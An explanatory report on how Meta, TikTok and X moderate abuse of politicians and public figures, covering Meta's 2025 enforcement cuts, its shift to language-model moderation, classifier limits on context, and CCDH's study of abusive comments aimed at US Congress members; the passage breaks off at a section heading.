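The numbers in the second row, which Ynetnews describes as public reports, are more likely to be removals that followed a report, because Meta publishes how much content it acted on and what share it found before anyone reported it. Many of the 35 million removals that Ynetnews calls automatic probably involved a person, because software can find a post and pass it to a reviewer. In the European Union, software made few of Facebook's removals for bullying or violence in the first half of 2025.

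Meta reported that in early 2025 it acted on less content across a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of it before users did, partly because of the January changes. Removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Proactive detection of bullying had fallen by 20% after three quarters, according to Social Media Today's reading of Meta's data. These figures are consistent with the direction of CCDH's totals but don't confirm the exact numbers.

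If 10% to 20% of the 35 million earlier removals were wrong, Meta mistakenly removed 3.5 to 7 million posts. Removals fell by 17.8 million, so even if Meta had eliminated all of those mistakes and made no new ones, at least 10.8 million of the missing removals would need another explanation. Mistakes could account for the whole fall only if more than half of the earlier removals were wrong. This is possible, since Meta's estimate was an average over many kinds of content and its classifiers may have been worse at hate and harassment, but it is far above any error rate Meta has given.

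The other explanations are that Meta now leaves up posts that break its rules, that its looser rules allow posts they once banned, or that people post less abuse. The last seems unlikely, because CCDH counted about three times as many abusive comments aimed at members of Congress after the change, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). Meta's published figures do not separate missed violations from newly permitted speech.

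Meta's main defence is that the prevalence of violating content stayed broadly stable. This defence is weaker for harassment, because Meta counts a post towards the prevalence of bullying only if a labeller can recognise the violation without a deeper understanding of its context or meaning. An insult that relies on readers knowing about a politician's dead child or an old court case would be missing from the figure both before and after the change.

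In one category, violent and graphic content, Meta reported that prevalence on Facebook rose in the second quarter of 2025 "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". It took further measures to limit the increase. This category covers gore rather than threats, but a higher threshold for hate speech produces the same trade-off between mistakes and prevalence.

User reports made up for very little of the lost detection. Removals after reports rose by half a million, about 3% of the 17.8 million drop in what Meta found itself. Someone has to see a post, object to it and report it, and members of a group that enjoys abusing a politician are unlikely to do so. Under some of the bullying rules, the target has to make the report personally. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to improve enforcement in these cases, in recommendations that SMEX lists. When a politician gets thousands of comments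 under each post, relying on reports means that someone has to read the abuse to get it removed.

### Language models take over the queue

The second change began as a way to free reviewers for harder cases. By May 2025 Meta was using large language models to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. It also said that the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. But if a model mistakes a threat for a joke, the threat leaves the queue without a reviewer reading it.

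In December 2025 Meta said it would move to the newer models over the next few years and need less human review. In a larger announcement on 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its reviewers. Accenture is one of these vendors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

Meta named repetitive reviews of graphic content as work for the models, along with areas where offenders constantly change tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Meta's examples of those decisions were appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It did not list appeals over removed posts. Someone whose joke about a prime minister is removed can still appeal, but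 Meta hasn't promised that a person will read the appeal.

The company published several early results with the announcement:

| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Stealing login details | Stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Impersonating celebrities | Cut user reports about the most impersonated by over 80% |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as much as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
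| Scam advertisements and other serious violations in ads | Cut views by 7% |

None of these tasks involves detecting hate speech, harassment or threats. The impersonation result matters to public figures because scammers use their names and faces, but recognising a fake account is a different problem from deciding whether "somebody should deal with her" is a threat. A fake account leaves evidence in its profile details and posting patterns, which Meta says the models analyse.

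Meta did not say in either of its two announcements that day that it would resume searching for less severe hate and bullying, which it stopped doing in 2025. A more accurate model helps with these posts only if Meta runs it on them.

### Ninety per cent of what?

According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. It expected to save billions of dollars a year but disputed that cost was the reason for the change. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) attributes a similar figure to Axios, but gives 50% as AI's share of content review at the time of writing rather than in 2025.

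Other outlets reported the 90% as a share of employees rather than requests. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* says that Meta will replace more than 90% of its content review employees for certain types of content. The two shares can differ because some requests take longer to review. If 90 of every 100 requests take half a minute each and the other ten take five minutes each, automating the 90 easy ones removes 45 of the 95 minutes of work, or less than half. Cutting 90% of reviewers would then leave too few to keep up with the hard requests.

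The 90% also describes only work that people used to do, not moderation as a whole. Automated systems already made 81% of Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, before most of this change. News stories also attached the 90% figure to a separate plan, which WYSU (2025) covered, to automate most of Meta's risk assessments for new product features.

The training data for Meta's new moderation models included earlier decisions on appeals by the human reviewers whom the models are replacing, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta had reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A test done before the switch would have to be repeated, because results from one model are weak evidence of how its replacement performs.

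Meta was also losing staff outside its review teams. In May 2026 it announced 8,000 job cuts, including some in the integrity teams that work on problems such as hate speech and incitement, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, an international network of digital-rights groups. APC argues that the loss will be most dangerous in countries where online incitement has already led to offline violence and where Meta's moderation was already poor.

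### What Meta's staff describe

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the transition had been "really a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their accounts. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or even half of their former size. One employee tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The employees said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often took down posts that broke no rule. Users then found it harder than before to get these mistakes corrected, even if they knew someone at the company.

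These accounts come from a few insiders, who notice failures more than correct routine decisions and whose own jobs may be at risk. The accounts include no error rates, but they agree with complaints other employees made to the Financial Times five months earlier that Meta was introducing the models too quickly and that the models blocked or hid harmless posts. Employees are also well placed to know whether a team still exists.

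Meta replied that its latest tests showed the models making 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content", while finding 10% more actual violations. It had given the same two figures in June. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't contradict most of what the employees said. A model can make fewer mistakes than the reviewers it replaces while its mistakes become harder to fix, because the people who used to fix them have gone.

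Meta's overall precision was 91% to 92% in mid-2026, which also gives no sign that wrongful removals had surged by then. But that average is made up largely of spam, so it could easily hide a problem with political speech in Tamil or Greek.

On 17 October 2026 Meta's systems took down the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, as it was holding a day of demonstrations. Many users suspected political censorship. *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports the explanation from Meta's spokesperson that a tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles and posts through the account in rapid bursts, which security software mistook for bot activity. Because no classifier had judged what the movement was saying, this widely publicised mistake is poor evidence for either side, but it shows how quickly an unexplained automated error can look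 like a political decision.

### How to read "13% fewer mistakes"

Meta hasn't said what counts as a mistake, which is the most basic difficulty. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts break a rule, and human reviewers remove 200 of them, miss 100 and wrongly remove 20 harmless posts. A model that finds 10% more violations would remove 220 of the 300 and miss 80.

The announcement could describe a model that removes fewer harmless posts than the reviewers did or one that removes more, depending on what "mistakes" means. If it means wrongful removals, 13% fewer would reduce them from 20 to about 17. If it means both wrongful removals and missed violations, the total would fall from 120 to about 104. Since 80 of those are missed violations, the other 24 must be wrongful removals, compared with the reviewers' 20.

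The importance of the 13% reduction in mistakes also depends on how often the human reviewers were wrong. If they erred on 10% of posts, the model would err on 8.7%; if they erred on 30%, it would still err on 26.1%. It is also unclear who the reviewers were. Before deployment, Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which would be a more demanding test than a comparison with contractors hurrying through a queue. But in its statement about the 13%, Meta refers only to "humans".

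Average accuracy can also improve while accuracy gets much worse for some users. If reviewers made mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the model made 20% fewer than they did on the nine-tenths of posts written in major languages but 50% more on the rest, the model would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Coverage means that the model will return a decision on a post in Amharic, for example, but doesn't guarantee that the decision will be right.

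Averages can also hide differences between kinds of abuse. Meta's March results for sexual solicitation showed twice as many violations found and over 60% fewer mistakes, far better than its later average improvements of 10% and 13%. If those averages include sexual solicitation, the gains elsewhere must be much smaller, and in some areas the models may be worse than people. A politician would need separate figures for threats, hateful conduct and harassment to know whether the change is likely to help her.

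The model's score also depends on who decided the correct answers. If experienced reviewers did so using Meta's usual criteria, the model is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes, such as the removal of the reply to Kishida. Meta has also decided to use AI in measuring prevalence, so if one model fails to remove a kind of coded abuse, a similar model counting what remains may miss it too.

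Sample size matters more for these breakdowns than for the overall claim. To distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 8.7% with the usual 95% confidence, Meta would need about 3,900 posts judged by people and another 3,900 judged by the model. Meta could easily do this for all content together, but doing it for harassment in each of several dozen languages would take much more work. Meta has not published how many posts it tested.

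Total errors could rise even if the error rate really fell. Models are cheap to run, so Meta could use them to check posts that reviewers never had time for. If the model in the example wrongly removes 17 posts per 1,000 instead of 20 but judges twice as many posts, wrongful removals rise from 20 to about 35. That might be justified if the model also finds twice as many threats, but the 13% figure alone isn't enough to judge.

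### The Oversight Board on automation

The Oversight Board accepts that platforms of this size need automation to detect violations, but it objects to enforcement that relies on automation alone when the technology has a limited ability to interpret context. The Board took this position before Meta's 2026 announcement, based mostly on cases involving older classifiers.

One of the Oversight Board's first cases concerned a Brazilian Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer, which a classifier trained to find nudity had removed. The words "breast cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image, and Meta's rules allow nudity for medical education. After the Board intervened, Meta improved the software's ability to read text in images. The fix relied on human reviewers, who over 30 days in 2023 were sent 2,500 pieces of content that Meta would previously have removed.

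By contrast, Meta left one harmful post up until the Board took the case. A Facebook user in Poland, whose biography openly described them as transphobic, posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves" and a reference to spring cleaning. Meta's automated systems missed the post's meaning, which was that transgender people should kill themselves. A language model that can read the image, text and biography together might do better than the older systems did, and this is the strongest reason to expect an improvement from Meta's change.

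The Board wants platforms to test new models in the languages of all their users, and warns against averages that over-represent English. It also asks them to give outside researchers access to data, to evaluate systems continually for the people most at risk, and to tell users whether a person or a machine removed their post. In its March announcements, Meta promised to test for accuracy and fairness and to consult the Board, but did not promise outsiders access to the test results.

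The Board is also concerned about speed, because an automated system can record several wrongful violations against an account before anyone notices, and enough violations will disable the account. In March 2026 Meta said that the Board would for the first time review the company's approach to disabling accounts. Appeals against disabled accounts are among the few decisions that Meta has explicitly reserved for people, so the review covers the part of the system where human judgement should be most evident.

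### TikTok's moderators

In October 2024, TikTok laid off several hundred people in Malaysia, many of them moderators. The company said automated technology already removed about 80% of the content that broke its guidelines.

The German union ver.di organised strikes in July 2025 over TikTok's plans to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin. The union said the company wanted to replace them with AI and outside contractors. A month later TikTok put several hundred moderation jobs at risk in Britain, where it said automation was behind more than 85% of its removals. The Communication Workers Union objected that the AI was not ready to replace experienced moderators and would leave users less safe. It also accused TikTok of trying to avoid a vote on union recognition.

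TikTok planned to move part of its British moderation work to other European offices and to contractors, so the number of jobs lost in London overstates how much software replaced human review. Moderators in other countries can be just as careful, but they may be less likely to know why a nickname for a British politician is a slur.

TikTok's percentages measure software's share of removals, which rises if people remove less, so they can't settle the dispute with the unions. Suppose software removes 85 abusive videos and moderators remove 15. If TikTok cuts some of the moderators and the rest find only five, software's share rises from 85% to 94%, while ten more abusive videos stay online. In the first half of 2026, software alone made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the EU. Some of the increase to that figure may reflect better software, and some may come from the comments that TikTok had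 begun to include in its count.

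## Why is abuse of public figures hard for classifiers to judge?

A platform's rules may allow an insult aimed at a minister but forbid the same insult aimed at a nurse. A classifier given only the words of the post will judge both insults the same way, so it will get one wrong. Abuse of public figures also often relies on nicknames, pictures or old news stories, or arrives as hundreds of messages that are each fairly mild. With politicians, platforms both leave up abuse and remove posts they should allow. Instagram has left up death and rape threats after people reported them, and Facebook has removed a cartoon attacking a head of state.

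### Why ministers get less protection

Meta wants people to be able to criticise those who are in the news or have a large audience. Its *Bullying and Harassment* policy defines public figures as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. The policy doesn't specify how much coverage is substantial, so a town councillor could become a public figure during a local scandal.

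Facebook's *Attacks on Public Figures* (2021), a paper for one of the company's policy meetings, acknowledged that lighter protection could expose public figures to posts that sexualise or degrade them. Later that year the company added some protections. Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) promised more protection to journalists and human rights defenders who had become famous involuntarily or because of their work. Meta calls such people "limited scope public figures", and it published the definition after the Oversight Board recommended doing so.

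Meta's bullying rules therefore protect a nurse, a journalist known only for her reporting, and a minister to different degrees. Calling any of them a whore breaks the rules. Calling the nurse or the journalist a pig also breaks them, but calling the minister a pig does not. Calling one of them pathetic breaks the rules only if the target is the nurse and she reports it herself.

Some rules also depend on whether the user makes sure the target will see the post. A call for a minister's death, or a remark that she is ugly, breaks Meta's bullying policy only if the user "purposefully" exposes her to it, for example by tagging her. Either one might be allowed under that policy on the user's own page, although Meta's separate rules on violence could still apply to the call for her death.

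The other large platforms have different rules on abuse of public figures. YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* make an exception for debate about people in power. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) has no separate standard for public figures, but X says in *About offensive content* that it does not remove posts just because they may offend. For TikTok, the table gives the rules in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). These took effect in September 2025, and TikTok announced a new version for 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

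| Platform | Insults to a public figure | Threats | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Allows most, but bans sexual slurs | Bans calls for violence under a separate policy | Bans severe sexual comments; removes other sexualised posts if the target confirms they are unwanted |
| X | Acts on some targeted insults | Bans explicit threats and expressing a desire for violence | Bans sexual objectification without consent |
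| YouTube | Bans prolonged insults about traits such as race or looks | Bans explicit and implied threats, and wishes for death | Bans lewd, degrading descriptions and fantasies of assault |
| TikTok | Allows more criticism than for private people | Bans threats and expressing a desire to harm | Bans unwanted sexual comments |

Platform rules protect public figures less than other people, and the difference is largest for ordinary insults. The rules on threats and hate speech are much the same for everyone. YouTube has applied its ban on insults about protected traits to public officials since 2019, according to *An update to our harassment policy* (2019).

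A classifier for insults needs to know who the target is, however well it interprets the text. Suppose users post "you're pathetic" 100 times on Facebook, 70 times to politicians and 30 times to private people who report it. A classifier that has only the text must give all 100 posts the same score. Meta would then either remove them all, including the 70 it should have left up, or leave them all up, including the 30 it should have removed.

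Some decisions also need information that only the target has, so software can find a post but can't determine whether it breaks the rules. Meta waits for a public figure or her representative to confirm that a sexualised post is unwanted, and X sometimes needs to hear from the target before it acts.

### Four replies to one minister

Grace Mensah is an invented transport minister. She is Black, she has just announced that a railway line will close, and there is an election on Thursday. The four replies in the table and their classifier scores are also invented.

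| Reply | Score | Breaks a rule? | What the platform needs to know | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You lying, useless disgrace. You've killed this town." | 0.85 | No | She is a minister, and "killed" refers to the railway | False positive |
| "We're going to bury you on Thursday." | 0.75 | No | Thursday is election day | False positive |
| "Lovely speech, minister", with three banana emojis | 0.05 | Yes | She is Black, and racists use bananas to compare Black people to monkeys | False negative |
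| "You leave Mill Road by the back door at six. I'll be waiting tonight." | 0.30 | Yes | The sender is a stranger, and she does leave that way | False negative |

If the platform removes everything that scores above 0.7, it removes the two replies it should allow and keeps the two it should remove. If it lowers the threshold to 0.25, it removes the threat but still removes both permitted replies. No threshold can remove the violations and keep the permitted replies, because the permitted replies score higher. Real classifiers do not always rank replies this badly, but the audits of commercial systems found that they also tend to react to aggressive words and miss hate that contains none.

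The first reply is harsh criticism of a politician's work. If Mensah were a ticket clerk and reported it, Meta would remove it as an attack on her character. A classifier that flagged the reply would have judged the wording correctly but failed to account for Mensah being a politician.

The second reply is a figurative threat, harmless only because of the date. If the election were a month away and Thursday were the day she met constituents in person, the police might want to see it. Even people who know the politics can get this wrong, as both of Meta's reviewers did with the reply telling Japan's prime minister to drop dead.

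The third sender attacks her race, so her office gives the sender no extra freedom. TikTok's hate speech rules, for instance, ban comparing people to animals. But the attack is hard to recognise. Three bananas under a minister's post about fruit imports are not abusive, so the classifier needs both the meaning of the code and the target's race. A system could look up the race of a well-known minister, but for a new council candidate it would have to guess from a name or photograph, which is unreliable and which many people would reasonably object to.

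The fourth reply contains no violent word, and her driver could have sent it. Whether it is a threat depends on whether she knows the sender and arranged to meet him. A mistake here is much more dangerous than a mistake on the other three, so it makes sense to have a person look at the message quickly when there is doubt. That is easier if reviewers aren't busy with thousands of replies like the first one.

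Language models should judge the second and third replies better than older classifiers do, if the platform gives them the election date and some facts about the target. The fourth would still be difficult to judge without her private knowledge. Both Meta and TikTok treat this kind of abuse as hard to moderate automatically. Meta says it relies on user reports partly because bullying and harassment are "highly personal by nature". TikTok reserves automatic removal for the clearest violations, such as nudity, and lists harassment and hate speech among the subjects that need moderators' understanding of context.

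### Hundreds of mild messages

Suppose 600 people each send Mensah one reply in a day, or about one every two and a half minutes, telling her that she is ugly, stupid or unwanted. The classifier scores each reply at about 0.4, and the platform acts only on scores above 0.7, so it removes none of them.

Scoring posts one at a time can't detect this, because the harm comes from the number of messages. X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) says that the company acts on a post when that "specific post" violates its rules. X also bans accounts from repeatedly posting malicious replies to someone, but that rule is a poor fit for 600 accounts that each send one reply. X, YouTube and TikTok ban users from urging others to harass someone. An organiser can avoid that rule by quoting the minister's post with a sneer and leaving followers to send abuse without being asked.

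Meta's rule against mass harassment protects anyone whom a campaign targets through personal spaces such as an inbox or profile, and it applies the stricter standard for private people there. An insult that Meta would normally allow against Mensah can therefore break the rules if it is sent to her inbox as part of a campaign. Elsewhere on the platform, the rule protects only people at heightened risk, including election officials and, in some countries, opposition figures at election time. A government minister doesn't qualify just by holding office. Meta also needs extra information before it enforces the rule, so a classifier's score for one message isn't enough.

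Counting messages would create a different error. If Mensah had just voted to close a hospital, 600 angry replies in a day would be ordinary democratic protest. Identical wording suggests coordination, but campaign groups also give supporters template messages to send to representatives. A system that hid every sudden wave of hostile replies would keep voters' messages from politicians when voters most wanted to reach them.

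The British journalist Carole Cadwalladr faced a long campaign of abuse. She had exposed how the firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. In *Carole Cadwalladr*, Posetti, Maynard and colleagues analysed nearly 2.1 million English-language tweets directed at her between December 2019 and mid-January 2021. Their language-processing software identified 10,400 as clearly abusive.

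That is about 0.5% of the tweets, or about 25 clearly abusive tweets a day out of about 5,100, for more than 13 months. A platform that looked only at the percentage might see a minor problem. The count is approximate because the software will have flagged some tweets that weren't abusive and missed some that were.

Much of the abuse of Cadwalladr was ridicule. Users typically called her a "mad cat lady", "hysterical" or a "conspiracy theorist", and mocked her for being middle-aged, single and childless. "Conspiracy theorist" is a normal thing to call a journalist whose reporting you don't believe, so banning the term would be absurd. Posetti and colleagues concluded that the main purpose of the abuse was to discredit her work. Cadwalladr told them that the abuse was hardest to counter when members of parliament and other journalists joined in. Their tweets might encourage others to abuse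 her without breaking any rule.

The data predate Twitter's staff cuts and today's language models, so the study documents the problem but does not test current moderation. Courts have trouble with accumulated harm too. In 2026 a Slovak court recognised that an extremist's statements about the journalist Zuzana Kovačič-Hanzelová, who had suffered years of online abuse, were vulgar, but ruled that the harm did not reach the threshold for defamation (Michalko, 2026, *Online violence against women in public life threatens democracy*).

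### Pictures and references to the past

A post can attack someone through its image alone. YouTube's policy gives the example of a film clip in which someone is shot dead, edited so that a real person's face covers the actor's. A text classifier would have only the caption, and an image classifier might recognise only a film scene. To detect the attack, the system has to match the face to a real person.

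Generative AI has made such images easy to produce. *The Cost of Candidacy* (Kisejjere and Nyamwire, 2026) found that women in politics faced deepfakes, fabricated footage and sexualised composite images in the 2025 elections in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire. A new image has no match in a platform's bank of known material, so the software has to judge it from scratch.

References to past events are harder still. Jo Cox, a British member of parliament, was murdered in 2016. The message "Remember Jo Cox", sent to another MP, could be a tribute from a colleague or a threat from a stranger. It is probably a tribute on the anniversary of Cox's death, but it is alarming as a reply to an MP's post saying where she will be speaking that evening. Even with information about who Cox was, a model could still need the date, the preceding post and the sender's history to tell a tribute from a threat.

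### What happened when people reported the abuse

In 2024 CCDH tested how Instagram handled abuse of ten women politicians in the United States, five from each main party. They included Kamala Harris, Nancy Pelosi and Marjorie Taylor Greene. CCDH analysed more than half a million comments on their posts and flagged over 20,000 as toxic, according to Reuters' *CSO's report exposes Instagram's failure to curb hate speech against women politicians* (2024).

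Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) then reported 1,000 abusive comments through Instagram's own tools and checked them a week later, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram Ignoring Hate Speech?*. By CCDH's count, Instagram had failed to act on 93% of them, including death and rape threats. CCDH's *Abusing Women in Politics* (2024) concluded that Instagram "may as well not be trying at all". Of 105 comments about Harris, 97 were still up, according to Axios' *Instagram left up racist, sexist attacks on women lawmakers, study says* (2024).

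Axios pointed out that a toxic comment doesn't necessarily break Instagram's rules. This matters most for politicians, because Meta lets users insult them. But it can't easily explain why Instagram acted on only about 70 of the 1,000 comments. Even if only half of the comments broke a rule, and all 70 were in that half, Instagram would have left up about 430 of 500 violations, or 86%. For Instagram to have removed even half of the violations, no more than about 140 comments could have broken a rule, which is hard to believe because CCDH selected all 1,000 for sexist and racist abuse and threats.

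Like the tests of X, this one measures how a platform responds to reports, not how much abuse its classifiers find. Instagram may have closed some of the reports automatically, or its reviewers may have judged the comments acceptable. The 93% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two would call for different remedies.

The test also took place before Meta cut back its proactive enforcement in January 2025, so Instagram was already responding poorly to reports about politicians when Meta decided to rely more on user reports. British Future's smaller, later test of racist posts about Kemi Badenoch on X had a similar result.

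### Criticism that platforms removed by mistake

Meta has wrongly removed posts about several heads of government and state. In 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon in which the beard of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, formed a fist around a chained woman. The caption used the protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei". The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters also use it to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta removed the post under its rules on violence and incitement. The Oversight Board overturned the decision in January 2023, finding that the slogan was political rhetoric and not a threat.

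In December 2022 a user in Peru wrote that "we" would hang President Pedro Castillo, and compared him to Mussolini. The user explained in the same post that this was a metaphor for suspending him from office, so the text itself contained the context a reviewer or model needed. Meta removed the post anyway, and restored it after the Board took up the case. Congress removed Castillo from office that same month, so the user lost the post just when the argument mattered, and restoring it later couldn't undo that.

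Slur rules can cause the same problem. In 2021 the Board overturned the removal of a video in which Colombian protesters mocked President Iván Duque with a word that Meta treated as an anti-gay slur. The Board accepted that the word was a slur but considered the video newsworthy. A classifier that correctly detected the slur would still have led the platform to remove newsworthy footage of a political protest.

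These cases show that violent metaphors, slogans and crude jokes, all long common in political argument, are at risk of being misjudged. They don't establish how often such mistakes happen, because the Board picks a handful of cases from a very large number of appeals. They also don't show whether software or a person made the original errors.

Outsiders can't run the equivalent of the Instagram test for wrongly removed criticism, because they can't see the posts a platform has taken down. They can count only the abuse it leaves up. As a result, there are percentages for missed abuse but mostly individual cases for wrongful removal, which can make wrongful removal look rarer than it is. Platforms have the missing data, but Facebook's published figures on appeals do not separate posts about politicians from posts about private individuals.

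Even a low error rate could silence many critics. Suppose a minister receives 5,000 replies in a day, of which 50 break a rule and 1,000 are rude but allowed. A system that removes 5% of the rude but allowed replies would wrongly take down 50, the same number that broke a rule.

### Who receives the abuse and how they respond

The Technical University of Munich and HateAid, a German human rights organisation, surveyed 1,114 politically active people between April and October 2024. About two-thirds were politicians, from local councils to the European Parliament, and most of the others were activists, academics or journalists. In HateAid's *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* ("Attacked and left alone"), 58% of respondents reported experiencing online abuse, including 63% of women and 53% of men.

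Men and women differ more in the kind of abuse they receive and in how it affects them. The next table covers respondents who had experienced abuse.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Received threats of sexual violence | Almost 25% | 3% |
| Received threats of other physical violence | 43% | 51% |
| Cut back their use of social media | 66% | 53% |
| Thought at least sometimes about avoiding positions that attract abuse | 49% | 30% |
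| Considered leaving political work altogether | 22% | 10% |

Among all respondents, including those who had experienced no abuse, about 14% of the women and 5% of the men had considered leaving because of abuse. Having considered leaving does not mean that they will leave, although one federal politician told the researchers that she was going to resign.

The sample is not representative. People who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the 58% figure. People who had already left politics because of abuse were less likely to be in the survey, which would lower the figures on withdrawal. Respondents who had experienced online abuse were also more likely to report violence offline (71%, against 47% of the others). This doesn't prove that one led to the other, since well-known politicians attract more of both.

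Later studies describe the same kinds of withdrawal, mostly among women. Ofcom's *Experiences of online hate and abuse among women in politics* (2025) draws on a survey and interviews with 23 current and former British MPs. They described the abuse as constant, and some said it had contributed to their own withdrawal from political life or that of people they knew. The group is too small to show how common this is, but it includes former MPs, whom a survey of serving politicians would miss. A 2026 study by UN Women found that 41% of respondents now censor themselves online, according to Michalko.

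Kisejjere and Nyamwire studied online abuse of women in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire by analyzing more than 100,000 posts and holding discussions among 36 women. The number of posts nearly tripled during Tanzania's election period. Abuse focused on women's bodies, sexuality and marital status instead of their policies, and some women withdrew from platforms or from public life. Few made formal reports, so a platform that relies on reports will miss much of this abuse.

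Better classifiers could prevent only part of this withdrawal. In the German survey, most attacks concerned the target's political position, and many of those were probably insults that platforms choose to allow, so even a perfect classifier would leave them up. It would remove the rape threats, which almost a quarter of the abused women had received, but it wouldn't identify the senders. Only 30% of the abused respondents had filed a criminal complaint, and a common obstacle was that the attackers used pseudonyms or private profiles.

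## Did abuse of politicians rise after platforms cut moderation?

Members of the US Congress received more than three times as many abusive comments on Facebook in the six months after Meta cut back its automated enforcement in January 2025 as in the six months before, according to a large study. But people also posted about two and a half times as many comments of all kinds, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase in abuse. The share of comments containing threats or hate also rose, probably in part because of weaker moderation. It is hard to tell how much moderation contributed, because Meta began recommending more political posts at about the same time and a new president took office. The evidence about politicians on Twitter before and after the 2022 moderation cuts is much weaker.

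### Eight million comments

CCDH's study *Safety Off*, published in June 2026, covers the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* (2026). CCDH collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts and used an AI system to pick out those that seemed to break Meta's rules on violence and incitement, hateful conduct, or bullying and harassment. Ynetnews reports that the system used two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and was about 79% accurate when people checked its results.

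The violent comments called for politicians' murder, assault or rape, or for their deaths in general. The hateful ones used slurs or stereotypes about traits such as race and religion. According to Security Management, harassment of women often involved gendered slurs and sexualised remarks, and a minority of commenters published lawmakers' home addresses or phone numbers or asked others to do so.

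CCDH judged both periods by Meta's current rules. Attacks that Meta banned in 2024 but now allows therefore count in neither period, so Meta's looser definition of hateful conduct can't have caused the increase by changing what was counted. It could still have encouraged people to post worse abuse.

The next table shows CCDH's counts and shares calculated from the total comments in each period. The totals come from Ynetnews and add up to 7.8 million, which fits CCDH's "nearly 8 million".

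| | Six months before | Six months after | Change in number | Share before | Share after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | +155% | | | |
| Abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | +225% | 1.1% | 1.4% | +28% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | +322% | 0.08% | 0.14% | +66% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | +335% | 0.31% | 0.54% | +71% |
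| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | +154% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0% |

If abuse had grown only as fast as commenting in general, the 100 members would have received about 61,000 abusive comments in the second period, including 4,600 threats. They received 78,000, including 7,600 threats. The extra 17,000 must be due to weaker moderation, more abusive commenters or some error in the study. Harassment, however, grew almost exactly as fast as commenting in general.

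### What the politician sees and what Meta removes

Politicians have good reason to care about the number of threats rather than their share of all comments. The 7,600 threats average 76 per member over six months, or about three a week, up from about one every ten days before the change. A threat is no less frightening when more harmless comments surround it, and someone in the office still has to decide whether to call the police. The number also varied widely between members. Marjorie Taylor Greene received the most abusive comments of the 100, according to WIRED, and she later gave threats to her life as one of her reasons for stepping away from public life.

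The share of comments that are abusive is more useful than the number for judging moderation. If twice as many people comment, and neither their behaviour nor Meta's moderation changes, twice as many abusive comments will stay up. A higher share means that Meta is removing less of the abuse or that people are posting proportionally more of it.

Fewer removals could explain the whole rise in the share of threats only if Meta had been removing many of them before January. If people posted threats at the same rate in both periods, Meta would have had to remove at least 40% of them before January, even if it removed none afterwards. Meta's removals across the three policy areas fell by about half. If the share of threats it removed also halved, that share would have had to fall from 57% to 28% to explain the whole rise.

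That is possible but high, given that the leaked 2021 estimate for violence and incitement was below 1% and Facebook's recent EU figure for violations of all kinds was 52%. For moderation to explain the quadrupling in the number of threats, rather than in their share, Meta's removal rate for threats would have had to fall from 87% to 43%. The headline figure is therefore too large to be plausibly caused by changes in moderation alone.

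The changes in the three categories also don't fit any single explanation very well. Meta cut proactive enforcement against both harassment and hate, but of the two, only the share of hate rose. One possible reason is that software had removed less of the harassment to begin with. In the European Union, software made about half of Facebook's removals for hateful conduct but few of those for bullying. Software also made few of the removals for violence, so by that reasoning the share of threats should hardly have changed, but it rose by two-thirds.

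Threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900, or by 138%, which is less than the rise in comments overall. If CCDH found them among the same 8 million comments, their share fell slightly. This also fits poorly with the idea that the platform had become much worse at removing threats, because it should then have left up a larger share of those against Trump, unless it made a special effort to remove them.

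### More politics in the feed

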